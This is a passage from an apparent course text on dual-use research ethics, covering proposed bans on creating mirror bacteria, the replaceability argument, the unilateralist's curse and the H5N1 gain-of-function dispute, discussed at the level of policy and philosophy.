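Imperiale and Casadevall, two microbiologists who served on the American biosecurity board from its beginning, argued against banning kinds of experiment in their 2018 article. They thought the official definition of DURC depended too much on what a person could reasonably anticipate, which most scientists and editors are poorly equipped to judge. They also thought lists of dangerous agents draw attention away from agents that aren't on them, and noted that few experts foresaw the Zika virus. They wanted reviewers to accept more risk when the scientific question is more important. They thought a gain-of-function experiment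 might be justified, under safe conditions, to find out whether a particular animal virus could spread among mammals, but not to give HIV new ways to spread.

Imperiale and Casadevall reduced this approach to three questions, which they applied to mirror biology in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (June 2026). Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and known life overwhelmingly uses one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the mirror forms. The answers below follow the paper.

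| Question | Mirror molecules | Mirror organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work address a problem that needs solving to protect humanity from a significant threat? | Largely yes. They could treat dangerous infections or help to detect them. | No. Organisms could manufacture useful molecules, but scientists can look for safer ways to do that. |
| Have people with suitable expertise carefully discussed the benefits and risks? | Largely yes. | The discussion is under way, and its consensus so far is that the risks far outweigh the benefits. |
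| Can researchers minimise the risks? | Largely yes, though someone should watch for long-term effects of such durable molecules. | Doubtful. The strictest containment would be impractical for mass production, and even a remote chance of escape matters. |

The first question is demanding, since most good science does not protect humanity from anything, but Imperiale and Casadevall intend it only for experiments that pose a significant threat of harm. The second question needs rewording because, taken literally, it is only about whether a discussion has occurred, and a project could pass even if every expert had condemned it. Imperiale and Casadevall plainly want the experts' conclusion to count.

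Two authors who had argued against prohibitions thus concluded that a whole class of work should not go ahead. These positions are consistent, because they weighed the class once and found that every likely member of it failed for the same reasons. They wrote that the risks "currently" outweigh the benefits, so they would presumably weigh it again if the facts changed.

### The case against mirror life

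Mirror organisms once looked like a safety measure. In *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026) recall how enthusiastic Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church were about them in their book *Regenesis*. Mirror life would supposedly be unable to interact with other living things, so scientists could experiment on it in isolation and industry could use it without worrying about infection.

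In December 2024, Church and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), calling for nobody to create mirror life. The group included specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity. Two members later wrote in Think Global Health that some of the scientists had spent years working toward the technology. Most had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

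The argument against creating mirror bacteria starts from the fact that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get through the skin or the gut, and a healthy body clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host, even without special adaptation to it. The same mismatch might protect them from many of the predators and viruses that keep other bacteria in check. They could then spread through soil and water and repeatedly expose people, animals and crops.

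The group could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause deadly infections in people and in a large share of other species. Even if the bacteria infected far fewer kinds of plants and animals, they might still do permanent harm. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world. The benefit would be a new way to make molecules that chemists can make by other means.

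With mirror bacteria, accidents matter at least as much as misuse. A laboratory could design its bacteria to depend on something that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and accidents happen even in laboratories with the strictest containment. Misuse would become a danger later. Creating the first mirror bacterium would take large investments and major technical advances, far beyond what a novice could manage, but once someone had succeeded, other people could repeat the work without the safeguards or remove them from an existing strain. A group considering such a project could therefore cause a catastrophe even if nobody misused its work, so it does not need to estimate how many people want to commit mass murder before deciding against the project.

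Mirror life also avoids a contradiction in strong versions of the precautionary principle, which can count against both doing research and forgoing it. Bird flu research raises this problem because a pandemic may start naturally. According to Adamala and colleagues, existing life could not evolve into mirror life, and not creating it exposes nobody to a comparable danger. The case meets Gardiner's first three conditions fairly well, because the probabilities are unknown, the lost benefits are modest and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth condition, whether that outcome is realistic.

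The group recommended that authorities not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and that funders announce they will not pay for it. Both recommendations would apply even to bacteria with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Lean and colleagues call the proposal "anticipatory research restraint" because it would block a line of research before the capability exists.

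### The response in 2025 and 2026

Governments and scientific bodies responded quickly to the warning. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists many of the responses. The UK Government Office for Science held an expert meeting in January 2025, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser. The meeting's record supports guidelines to manage mirror molecules and to prevent mirror organisms that can replicate. Further meetings followed that year in Paris, in Manchester and at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In September, Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues.

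In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a briefing in March. Most of these responses are non-binding advice. The American policy of July 2026 goes further by withholding federal money from attempts to create mirror life.

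There is still time to agree on more. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) reported in November that mirror life did not yet exist and that scientists might be able to develop it in the next 10 to 30 years.

### Which earlier steps to restrict

A ban on only the finished organism would let a laboratory do everything except the last step. Adamala and colleagues would therefore also prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They suggest that authorities consider monitoring purchases of some mirror materials. Anyone who tried to make mirror bacteria should still face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. But Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for medicine, and they would let most research on artificial cells continue.

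Other scientists would put the boundary elsewhere. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two symposia in Japan that discussed the question in 2025. Daisuke Kiga, a synthetic biologist, would allow mirror artificial cells, arguing that they would be extremely fragile, though he admitted that someone might upgrade them. He thought the most workable restriction would cover the mirror genes needed for such an upgrade. A chief scientist at a biotechnology company expected a firm with a mirror system for making proteins to sell it as long as there was demand, though probably only to authorised customers. Most participants resisted the red line when they imagined that it might include their own research.

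Lean and colleagues doubt that the danger begins at any single point. They place mirror life at the far end of a range that starts with the modified messenger RNA in today's vaccines, which resists breakdown a little better than the natural kind. They consider current products vastly safer, because messenger RNA cannot replicate. But durability and invisibility to the immune system can increase in steps too small to alarm a regulator. They would therefore track durability, immune invisibility and the ability to replicate across whole research programmes, and hold a new review as each property advances. Such reviews could catch gradual change that a fixed boundary would miss, but they would also bring back the case-by-case judgment that a red line is supposed to avoid.

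Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, are more hopeful about the possible benefits of mirror bacteria, including very long-term information storage. But they also warn that as each step becomes normal, people set a higher bar for what counts as radical. This is a reason to set the boundary before laboratories approach it.

### What the critics doubt

Some critics think the danger is exaggerated. At one of the Japanese symposia, the evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa argued that mirror bacteria would adapt slowly because they would struggle to find nutrients and could not acquire useful genes from natural life. A strain that could not make certain essential compounds would probably die out before it evolved the ability. A theoretical physicist at the other meeting guessed that a single escaped organism would have almost no chance of surviving. Imperiale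 and Casadevall add that mammals can make antibodies against some mirror molecules, but they doubt that this response would be enough protection.

These arguments give reasons to think disaster is less likely, but they don't show that its probability is negligible. A spill would release far more than one organism. If a billion escaped and each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of establishing itself, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. But organisms from the same flask share the same weaknesses, so their chances would not be independent, and the physicist could still be right. Furusawa's argument is strongest for a strain with built-in weaknesses, but other laboratories might later make sturdier strains.

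Other critics object to deciding so early. Yoshihiro Shimizu, whose work aims to create artificial cells that can reproduce, argued that restricting a field closes off possibilities nobody can predict. He would let research continue if containment could guarantee safety. Wataru Aoki pointed out that people can easily imagine a new technology's risks, but its benefits become clear only as it develops. Several participants feared rules like those on genetic modification, which they thought had held back research and proved hard to remove. In a 2025 commentary in *Nature*, the chemist Ting Zhu also called for careful attention to what scientists have actually learned, given the "countless unanswered questions".

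Most researchers at the artificial-cell meeting saw no problem with creating mirror entities that people could control, such as fragile artificial cells, as long as laboratories contained them rigorously. Fujiwara and colleagues concede that this may reflect who attended. Because researchers have an interest in keeping their own field open, the warning from scientists who had hoped to build mirror life is somewhat more persuasive, though they could still be wrong.

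The critics' best point is that the promise to reconsider the ban is empty if only creating mirror life could show that it is safe. Experts at the British meeting accepted that many of the risks will remain unclear unless it is created. Adamala and colleagues answer that scientists can study how the immune system responds to mirror molecules without building anything alive. Those experiments could test a central part of the argument for a ban, and clear proof that immune systems cope well would weaken the case considerably. Scientists would learn much less from them about how mirror bacteria would behave in soil or the sea, so the ban might last indefinitely, which its supporters can accept because they expect to lose very little.

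### When a red line can work

A red line needs a boundary that outsiders can recognise. "A living mirror organism" is fairly clear, but Imperiale and Casadevall complain that people use "gain of function" both for harmless everyday experiments and for those that could create a dangerous agent. They say the confusion has even led to accusations of perjury in the US Congress. Boundaries that depend on purpose are also hard to enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on dangerous agents for peaceful purposes but, as the German Ethics Council notes, does not define which types and quantities those purposes justify. Adamala and colleagues would forbid some research because of its goal, which a laboratory could conceal, but their ban would also cover particular products, which an inspector could identify.

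Ruling out a kind of project is easier before anyone has much to lose. The bird flu dispute began only after two teams had made their viruses. No laboratory has a mirror bacterium, and few careers depend on having one. The resistance in Japan shows how quickly this changes as the limits get closer to work that people already do. Deciding early means deciding with less evidence, so the field should also agree on when to revisit the decision.

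The benefit lost to a ban has to be modest, or researchers will keep asking for exceptions. Participants in Japan cited human cloning as a rare example of an international ban that has held. Clones might have supplied organs for transplants, but people saw this benefit as limited compared with the ethical objections. Banning mirror organisms would also give up little, as long as chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. If those methods failed and an important medicine depended on mirror bacteria, support for the ban would probably weaken. Funders who want the ban to last therefore have good reason to pay for those other methods.

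Wide agreement is the hardest condition to meet, and a single group that ignores the rule can undo everyone else's restraint. Koichi Mikami, a social scientist at the Japanese meeting, said that countries never settled on common rules for genome editing and tend to keep their regulations lenient for economic reasons. The artist Ai Hasegawa compared the campaign against mirror life with the March 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest experiments for six months. AI development intensified after that letter. Mikami thought that scientists who call for regulation without considering how to bring it about are also irresponsible, and that agreement among hundreds of conference participants does not amount to public consent.

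The imaginary committee has to weigh the proposal on its merits rather than apply a red line. A rule against making laboratory techniques easier would forbid a large part of useful science, the treatment could save thousands of people, and no other funder has agreed to such a rule. The committee could still adopt a narrower rule for future rounds, such as refusing to fund any attempt to create a contagious agent that no existing vaccine or treatment could control. Applicants would know about the rule before they spent a year on a proposal, and the committee would not have to reconsider the rule each time someone submitted a brilliant proposal.

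## Does it matter if another group would do the work anyway?

Suppose the applicants tell the imaginary committee that a laboratory abroad is working on the same simplification and will publish it within two years. A refusal would then only delay the spread of the technique, and patients would lose the treatment without any lasting gain in safety. This is the replaceability argument. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, opens with a scientist who uses it to defend his job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he does not.

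The argument rests on two premises, either of which could be false. The first is empirical, that the result will come whether or not this group produces it. The second is moral, that a group does nothing wrong if the outcome would have been the same without it.

Even if both are true, the applicants can't discount the harm without also discounting the benefit. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where her replacement would save nine, so her taking the job saves only one more life a week. The same subtraction applies to the committee's worked example, in which the project saves 100 lives a year for 20 years and adds 100 expected deaths a year.

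| If the committee refuses | Lives saved by approving | Expected deaths added by approving | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else does the work | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| A rival produces the technique and the treatment two years later | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| A rival produces only the technique two years later | 2,000 | 200 | +1,800 |
| A rival produces the treatment by a safer route two years later | 200 | 2,000 | −1,800 |

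If a rival would do exactly the same work, the project adds less benefit and less harm in the same proportion, so a project that was not worth its danger before is still not worth it. The rival strengthens the applicants' case only in the third row, where it would release the dangerous technique without developing the treatment. That situation probably wouldn't last, because once the simpler technique is public, any other team could use it to develop the treatment.

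### How soon, how openly and against what defences

Sometimes another group would do the work anyway. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to sustain an explosive chain reaction, and assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. He was right, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. But another group might do the work next month or in thirty years, and a group that declines still prevents any harm its work would have caused before then.

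A delay prevents more deaths if other people use it to build defences. In the worked example, a three-year delay prevents 300 of the 2,000 expected deaths, or 15%. Suppose instead that a defence which removes 90% of the danger will be ready in three years. If the group publishes now, the expected deaths over 20 years are 300 before the defence arrives and 170 afterwards. If the group waits and the rival publishes in three years, only the 170 remain, so the delay prevents almost two-thirds of the deaths. A group that expects defences to improve therefore has more reason to wait, even if it is certain that someone will eventually publish.

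A rival might also reach the result without releasing it. Bostrom and his co-authors write that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm. The fact that four countries already had the knowledge would not have reassured anyone worried about a fifth getting it. When the worry is about people without training, publishing a result can still do harm if a competitor has kept it confidential, or if the competitor's paper is one only specialists can follow and the group intends to write one that beginners can.

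Applicants who argue that a rival would do the work anyway should be able to say who the rival is, whether it has the money and staff, when it expects to finish and what it plans to release. The committee has reason to insist on these details, because the thought of a replacement is comforting even when none exists. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) reports three experiments in which people held someone less responsible for a result the easier that person would have been to replace. It also describes an earlier experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which more people would let a mouse die for money when trading in a market, where a trader can reason that another would have made the deal, than when deciding alone.

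The claim that another group would do the work anyway is least plausible for the groups most likely to make it. A frontier group attracts funding by saying that few others could do what it does, so it can't easily tell a review committee that anybody could. Its work may also lead a rival to pursue the same result. If two laboratories each go ahead only because they expect the other to, both can truthfully say that the result was coming anyway, even though neither would have pursued it without the other.

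### When an act makes no difference

If the committee has confirmed that the other laboratory would publish the same technique on the same day, consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, have trouble objecting to the project. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that consequentialism condemns an act only when it makes a difference. Glover accepted this and held that an act that truly changes nothing is not wrong, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College.

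Many people find it hard to believe that a group isn't responsible for a harm if another group would have done the same work. If two careless owners each left a loaded rifle on a bench beside a footpath, and a passer-by used one to kill someone, each owner could correctly say that his own rifle made no difference, because the passer-by would have had the other. But the victim would still be dead because of what the two of them did.

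The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, a family to support and few job prospects. A laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George opposes such weapons, but he learns that if he refuses, someone much more zealous will take the job. If only results matter, George should clearly accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would advance more slowly.

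Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what George does himself, and treats his deepest commitments as preferences to weigh along with everybody else's. He also complained that the way utilitarians reach their answer cannot explain why George finds the choice difficult. He did not say the answer must be wrong, as Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) stresses. Critics reply that Williams offers George no guidance except to consult his commitments, and that George still has to ask whether those commitments are worth having.

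MacAskill grants that integrity may give George a reason to refuse the job, but thinks the reason disappears if George's commitment rests on a mistake. If George hates weapons research because weapons kill people, and taking the job would mean fewer deaths, then his own commitment gives him a reason to take it. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

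This reply helps research groups less than it seems to. George and Schindler improve matters by doing their jobs badly, but a group that wants to simplify a technique before its rival does intends to succeed. Schindler's example would support a group that joined a dangerous field to slow it down, which few groups propose in their grant applications.

Replaceability can even count against taking part. In *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants*, Talbot (2017) considers lawyers who defend people who ought to be punished. The usual justification is that the accused has a right to a defence. But if an equally good lawyer would take the case, the accused will have a defence anyway, and Talbot concludes that it is wrong for the first lawyer to take it. Similarly, a research group that needs the benefit of its treatment to excuse its part in creating a danger loses that excuse if another group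 would deliver the same treatment.

Wanting to avoid involvement is not a full reason to refuse either. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses ten thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man only a drop more. Some philosophers say that each person should still add a pint, to take part in the rescue or to express concern. Nefsky answers that adding water counts as taking part only if it might help, and that someone who only wanted to express concern could hold up a banner. She is writing about small contributions to a shared result, whereas one laboratory can release a technique by itself, but her reasoning still applies. A group that refuses only to show disapproval could publish a statement instead, so it needs some reason to think that refusing could affect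 what happens.

A refusal could usually make some difference. Glover described "spirals", in which a seemingly useless act influences other people, as when each voter who deserts a losing party makes the next more likely to leave. Similarly, one laboratory's refusal may make a funder hesitate or give a worried student elsewhere an example to cite. Pomona College's notes on Glover add that if people generally accepted the no-difference excuse, they would use bad versions of it to justify terrible behaviour. Because the claim that a refusal would change nothing is easy to make and seldom exactly true, the committee can demand strong evidence for it without settling the philosophical dispute.

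### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argue that the existence of other capable groups is a reason for more caution, whereas the replaceability argument treats it as a reason to go ahead. They describe situations in which several groups want what is best for everyone, and each can take some step alone, relying on its own judgment. The step will then happen too often, because a single group that overestimates the step's value can take it. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

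The probability is easy to derive. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each group has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. A single group correctly holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the groups' errors are independent, all *n* of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of groups | Chance that at least one proceeds, if each has a 5% chance of error |
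|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If 20 groups each judge correctly 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do the harmful work. To bring that chance down to 5%, each group would have to cut its error rate to about one in 390. Nobody in the example is selfish, reckless or biased toward action, so the risk would remain even in a field where everyone had good motives and nearly everyone had good judgment.

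Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 for a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

The recreation of horsepox is a less certain example of the unilateralist's curse than Austin's rabbits. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, raised the possibility that one scientist in a hundred had pursued work that ought to be left alone. Two leading journals rejected the horsepox paper before *PLOS One* published it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). This fits the pattern of the curse, because an author needs only one willing journal, whatever the others' reasons for refusing. But the curse applies only if the work did more harm than good. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis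 of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, judged that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of people.

Experiments suggest that people do fall into the trap. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight studies with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. People often imposed an event on everyone when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They sometimes held back because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome. This reluctance reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, but in most cases people still acted too often.

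The unilateralist's curse and the replaceability argument both start from the fact that many groups could do the work. A group that makes the replaceability argument should ask why no other group has already done the work. The others may lack the money or may never have had the idea, in which case their inaction is not evidence against the project. But if several considered the project and decided against it, that is evidence that the group's own favourable judgment is mistaken.

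### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a group in this situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to prevent the extra harmful projects that the unilateralist's curse would otherwise produce.

The most obvious way to follow the principle is to consult the other groups and share data and reasoning. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, written for people on its courses, advises finding experienced mentors and checking one's reasoning with others before acting. Consultation may fail, though, because the groups may not know who the others are, and people can study the same facts and still disagree. Asking twenty laboratories whether an idea is too dangerous to share also involves sharing at least part of it with them.

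A group that cannot consult the others can reason as if its own decision settled the matter. Its choice changes little if another group is going to proceed, so it should concentrate on the case in which all the others have decided against the project. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad, and each group judges correctly three times in four. A group that thinks the project is good should be 75% confident if it has no other evidence. If one equally capable group has judged the project harmful, the two opinions cancel out and the first group's confidence should fall to 50%. With two such groups it should be 25%, and with four it should be less than 4%.

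*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* analyses a problem with this reasoning. If every group followed it and automatically held back, their inaction would be no evidence about the project, and each would again have grounds to trust its own impression. In the stable solution, a group with a favourable impression proceeds only some of the time, and less often the more groups there are. The chance that some group does the harmful work then need not approach certainty as the number of groups grows, although it can still be high.

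A majority vote does much better. If 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that more than half of them wrongly approve a harmful project is less than one in a billion. Where no vote is possible, a group can adopt the rule of going ahead only if it believes that most of the others would agree. It can also defer to an existing law or institution, or help to create one, as biologists did when they paused recombinant DNA experiments before Asilomar. A group can take any of these approaches without changing its mind about the project, and Bostrom and colleagues use the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for deference of this kind.

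They leave open who should have a vote. Counting only the groups able to do the work is simple, but it leaves out the people who would suffer if the work went wrong. It also excludes scientists who thought the work was a bad idea years ago and so never learned to do it, which biases the vote toward enthusiasts.

### What conformity could cost

The majority that a field defers to may be timid or mistaken. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress everywhere. One of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands when most of them saw no need. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the similar case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and would presumably have lost a vote among the officials who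 had access to them. They concede that the principle might not have improved history overall, but reply that people may remember the lone heroes better than the lone blunderers, and that modern science, which rewards originality, restrains mavericks less than the medieval Church did.

The objection is a good argument against applying the principle to all of science, but a weaker one against applying it only to the few projects that could let strangers cause a catastrophe. Semmelweis's advice that doctors wash their hands carried no such risk. If he had been wrong, they would have wasted some time and could then have stopped.

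A single group can also cause excessive caution. If a project needs ten approvals, and each reviewer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting good work, a good project will be rejected about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, so a field worried about one group going ahead alone should not respond by giving everyone a veto.

The assumption that the groups' errors are independent is also doubtful. Scientists in one field read the same papers, compete for the same grants and may share the same blind spots. If all 20 groups would make exactly the same mistake, the chance that at least one proceeds is 5%, not 64%, but a majority vote would also be wrong 5% of the time instead of almost never. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse but also make voting a less effective remedy. A group that wants advice should look for people whose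 training and interests differ from its own, because colleagues with the same training may all make the same mistake.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often take care of the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch that kind of error. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. A technique that lets novices do harm fits this description closely, because once it is published, no later trial would stop a reader from misusing it.

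### Leading in order to set the rules

A careful group may go further than saying that its refusal would change nothing. It may argue that someone will win the race anyway, and that the world will be safer if the winner takes precautions and can persuade others to copy them. Companies competing to develop AI also make this argument. It resembles the case for George taking the job, except that the group intends to work faster than its rivals.

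When the danger comes from strangers misusing a technique, they can use whichever version is least protected, so a careful group that releases it first, with safeguards, helps only if this changes what other groups release. Suppose, using invented figures, that a less careful rival would release a dangerous technique in five years, causing 100 expected deaths a year for the rest of a 20-year period, or 1,500 in all. A careful group could release it in two years with safeguards that halve the danger. If the rival then adopted the same safeguards or gave up, there would be 900 expected deaths over 18 years, and the careful group would have prevented 600. If the rival still released its own version on schedule without safeguards, there would be 150 expected deaths in the first three years and then the same 1,500, so the careful group would have made things worse.

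The group therefore needs evidence about its rivals as much as about itself. It should identify a competitor close behind and explain why that competitor would follow its example, perhaps because the group will hold a patent the competitor needs, or because a shared funder has agreed to make the safeguards a condition of its grants. It should also show that its own entry will not make the competitor hurry. A record of rivals copying its earlier precautions would help a great deal. It would also help if the group committed publicly, before starting the work, to what it will withhold and what would make it stop, and if someone outside the group could check that it kept to this.

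The history of the atomic bomb shows the danger of relying on guesses about what a rival might do. Rotblat first vowed to tell nobody what he had found, but when war came he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped start the British project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. Leo Szilard also pressed for the research out of fear. John Forge points out in Philosophy Now that even if an emergency justifies designing a weapon, the design outlasts the emergency and can pass out of its inventor's control.

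A group can also have influence without doing the dangerous work. Scientists who had worked toward mirror life, for example, had influence when they called for nobody to create it. If the applicants say they must lead in order to set standards, the committee can ask which standards they could not propose now. It can also ask whether they have spoken to the laboratory abroad, since that laboratory may be telling its own funder that it has to hurry because of the applicants' project.

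## Does a defensive purpose justify a dangerous project?

Many researchers who work on dangerous pathogens give a better reason for their work than rivalry. They say that people can't prepare for a threat they don't understand, and that nature or an enemy may produce the threat whether or not anyone has studied it. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection control at a California hospital, made this argument against the American funding ban of July 2026. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), he said that ending the funding "undermines our primary defense".

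A defensive purpose can't be enough to justify a dangerous project, because a group could defend designing almost any weapon by saying that it wanted to learn how to protect people from it. Still, laboratories usually have to grow a virus to test a drug against it, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop.

### When the argument works

A committee should credit a defensive project with the lives it might save only if the threat is real, the result will change what defenders do, defenders can act on it before attackers can, and no safer study would serve as well.

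If nature can't produce a pathogen and nobody else knows how to make it, a defensive study that shows how creates much of the danger it is supposed to guard against. American guidance from 2017 allowed funding for work on an enhanced pathogen only if the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, points out that the government's advisers had wanted to require that the pathogen could arise naturally, and that the looser wording might also allow work on pathogens that only an engineer would make.

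Defenders also have to act on the result. If a health ministry would buy the same vaccines and monitor the same farms whatever a study found, the study hasn't protected anyone.

Timing often favours the attacker. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, scientists designed the genetic sequence for a COVID-19 vaccine within days of obtaining the virus's genome, but testing took up most of the following year. Someone who wants to misuse a published technique doesn't need clinical trials. The attacker's advantage is greatest when the technique requires no training, because more people can use it immediately, while a vaccine still has to be manufactured, approved and administered.

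Because all four conditions must hold, a project can look fairly promising on each and still be unlikely to help. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that the threat is real, a 30% chance that defenders would then act differently, a 50% chance that they would act in time, and a 40% chance that they could not have learned the same thing from a safer study. Multiplying these gives 4.8%, so the committee should count a defence that could save 100,000 people as saving 4,800. A successful attack also depends on several conditions, so the committee should estimate its probability in the same way.

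### The bird flu experiments

The longest dispute over the defence argument concerns H5N1 bird flu. People caught the virus from birds, and about 60% of those known to be infected had died. But some prominent virologists doubted that it could ever spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin tried to find out whether it could. By late 2011 both had made viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people.

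Kawaoka believed the work had already been useful. He said the experiments had shown that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, so governments should keep replacing their vaccine stocks as they expired (*Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies*, from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service). He added that the results could help officials choose which strains to make vaccines against, since nobody could afford a vaccine for every strain. Supporters also expected the work to help people monitoring flu in birds recognise a dangerous strain sooner.

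In January 2012, while the American biosecurity board was still asking journals to withhold details of the two papers, flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year, then declared that the benefits outweighed the risks and that approved researchers had a "public health responsibility" to resume. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, complained that the flu researchers had ended the pause without giving funders, governments or international organisations a say.

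Accidents at American government laboratories led to a longer pause. In 2014 about 75 employees of the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in another agency's laboratory. That October the government stopped funding some gain-of-function studies of flu, SARS and MERS, and commissioned several reviews, including Selgelid's ethical analysis. It resumed funding in December 2017, with an extra review for the riskiest proposals. The 2026 ban goes further, though the government says the ban does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures.

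### What the critics found missing

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that the experiments would do little to change what defenders did. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, almost all of them H5N1. In that time, one of the main public databases received only about 1,400 complete or partial H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were over eight months old when they became public. A dangerous strain could have spread widely among birds before anyone compared it with a list of warning signs.

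Defenders might not act even on a clear warning. Another bird flu virus, H7N9, was already infecting people in China and had probably spread between some of them. This was much stronger evidence of danger than a wild virus's resemblance to a laboratory virus would have been, yet most of the country's live bird markets stayed open.

The case for better vaccines was also weak. Vaccine developers pointed out that they had made many vaccines without knowing in detail how the virus spread. The laboratory strains might not resemble the one that eventually caused a pandemic, and a genetic change that makes one flu virus more dangerous may do nothing in a close relative. In *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) replied to Kawaoka's argument about stockpiles that the United States had already bought tens of millions of doses of H5N1 vaccine. Stockpiling already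 made sense, they argued, so it was an exaggeration to call further support for it a major benefit.

Lipsitch and Galvani set these doubtful benefits against a calculation of the danger. American laboratories with the relevant level of containment had about two infections for every 1,000 years of operation. Ten laboratories working for ten years would therefore have a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

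of infecting at least one worker. If each infection had a 10% chance of spreading widely, which was near the bottom of the published estimates, the programme would have about a 2% chance of starting a major outbreak. Fouchier objected that the 11 infections behind the estimate involved no viruses and that none had spread to anyone else. Lipsitch and Galvani answered that the engineered flu viruses would probably be more contagious than the bacteria in those cases. They also worried that publication would help less careful laboratories to repeat the work.

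One defender of the experiments, writing on the virology blog virology.ws, said that critics had misunderstood the purpose of the work and that the usual justification for it, better vaccines and early warning, was the wrong one. The experiments may well have been valuable as basic science, but a funder that approved them because they would protect people needs some other evidence that they did.

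### Could a safer study do the job?

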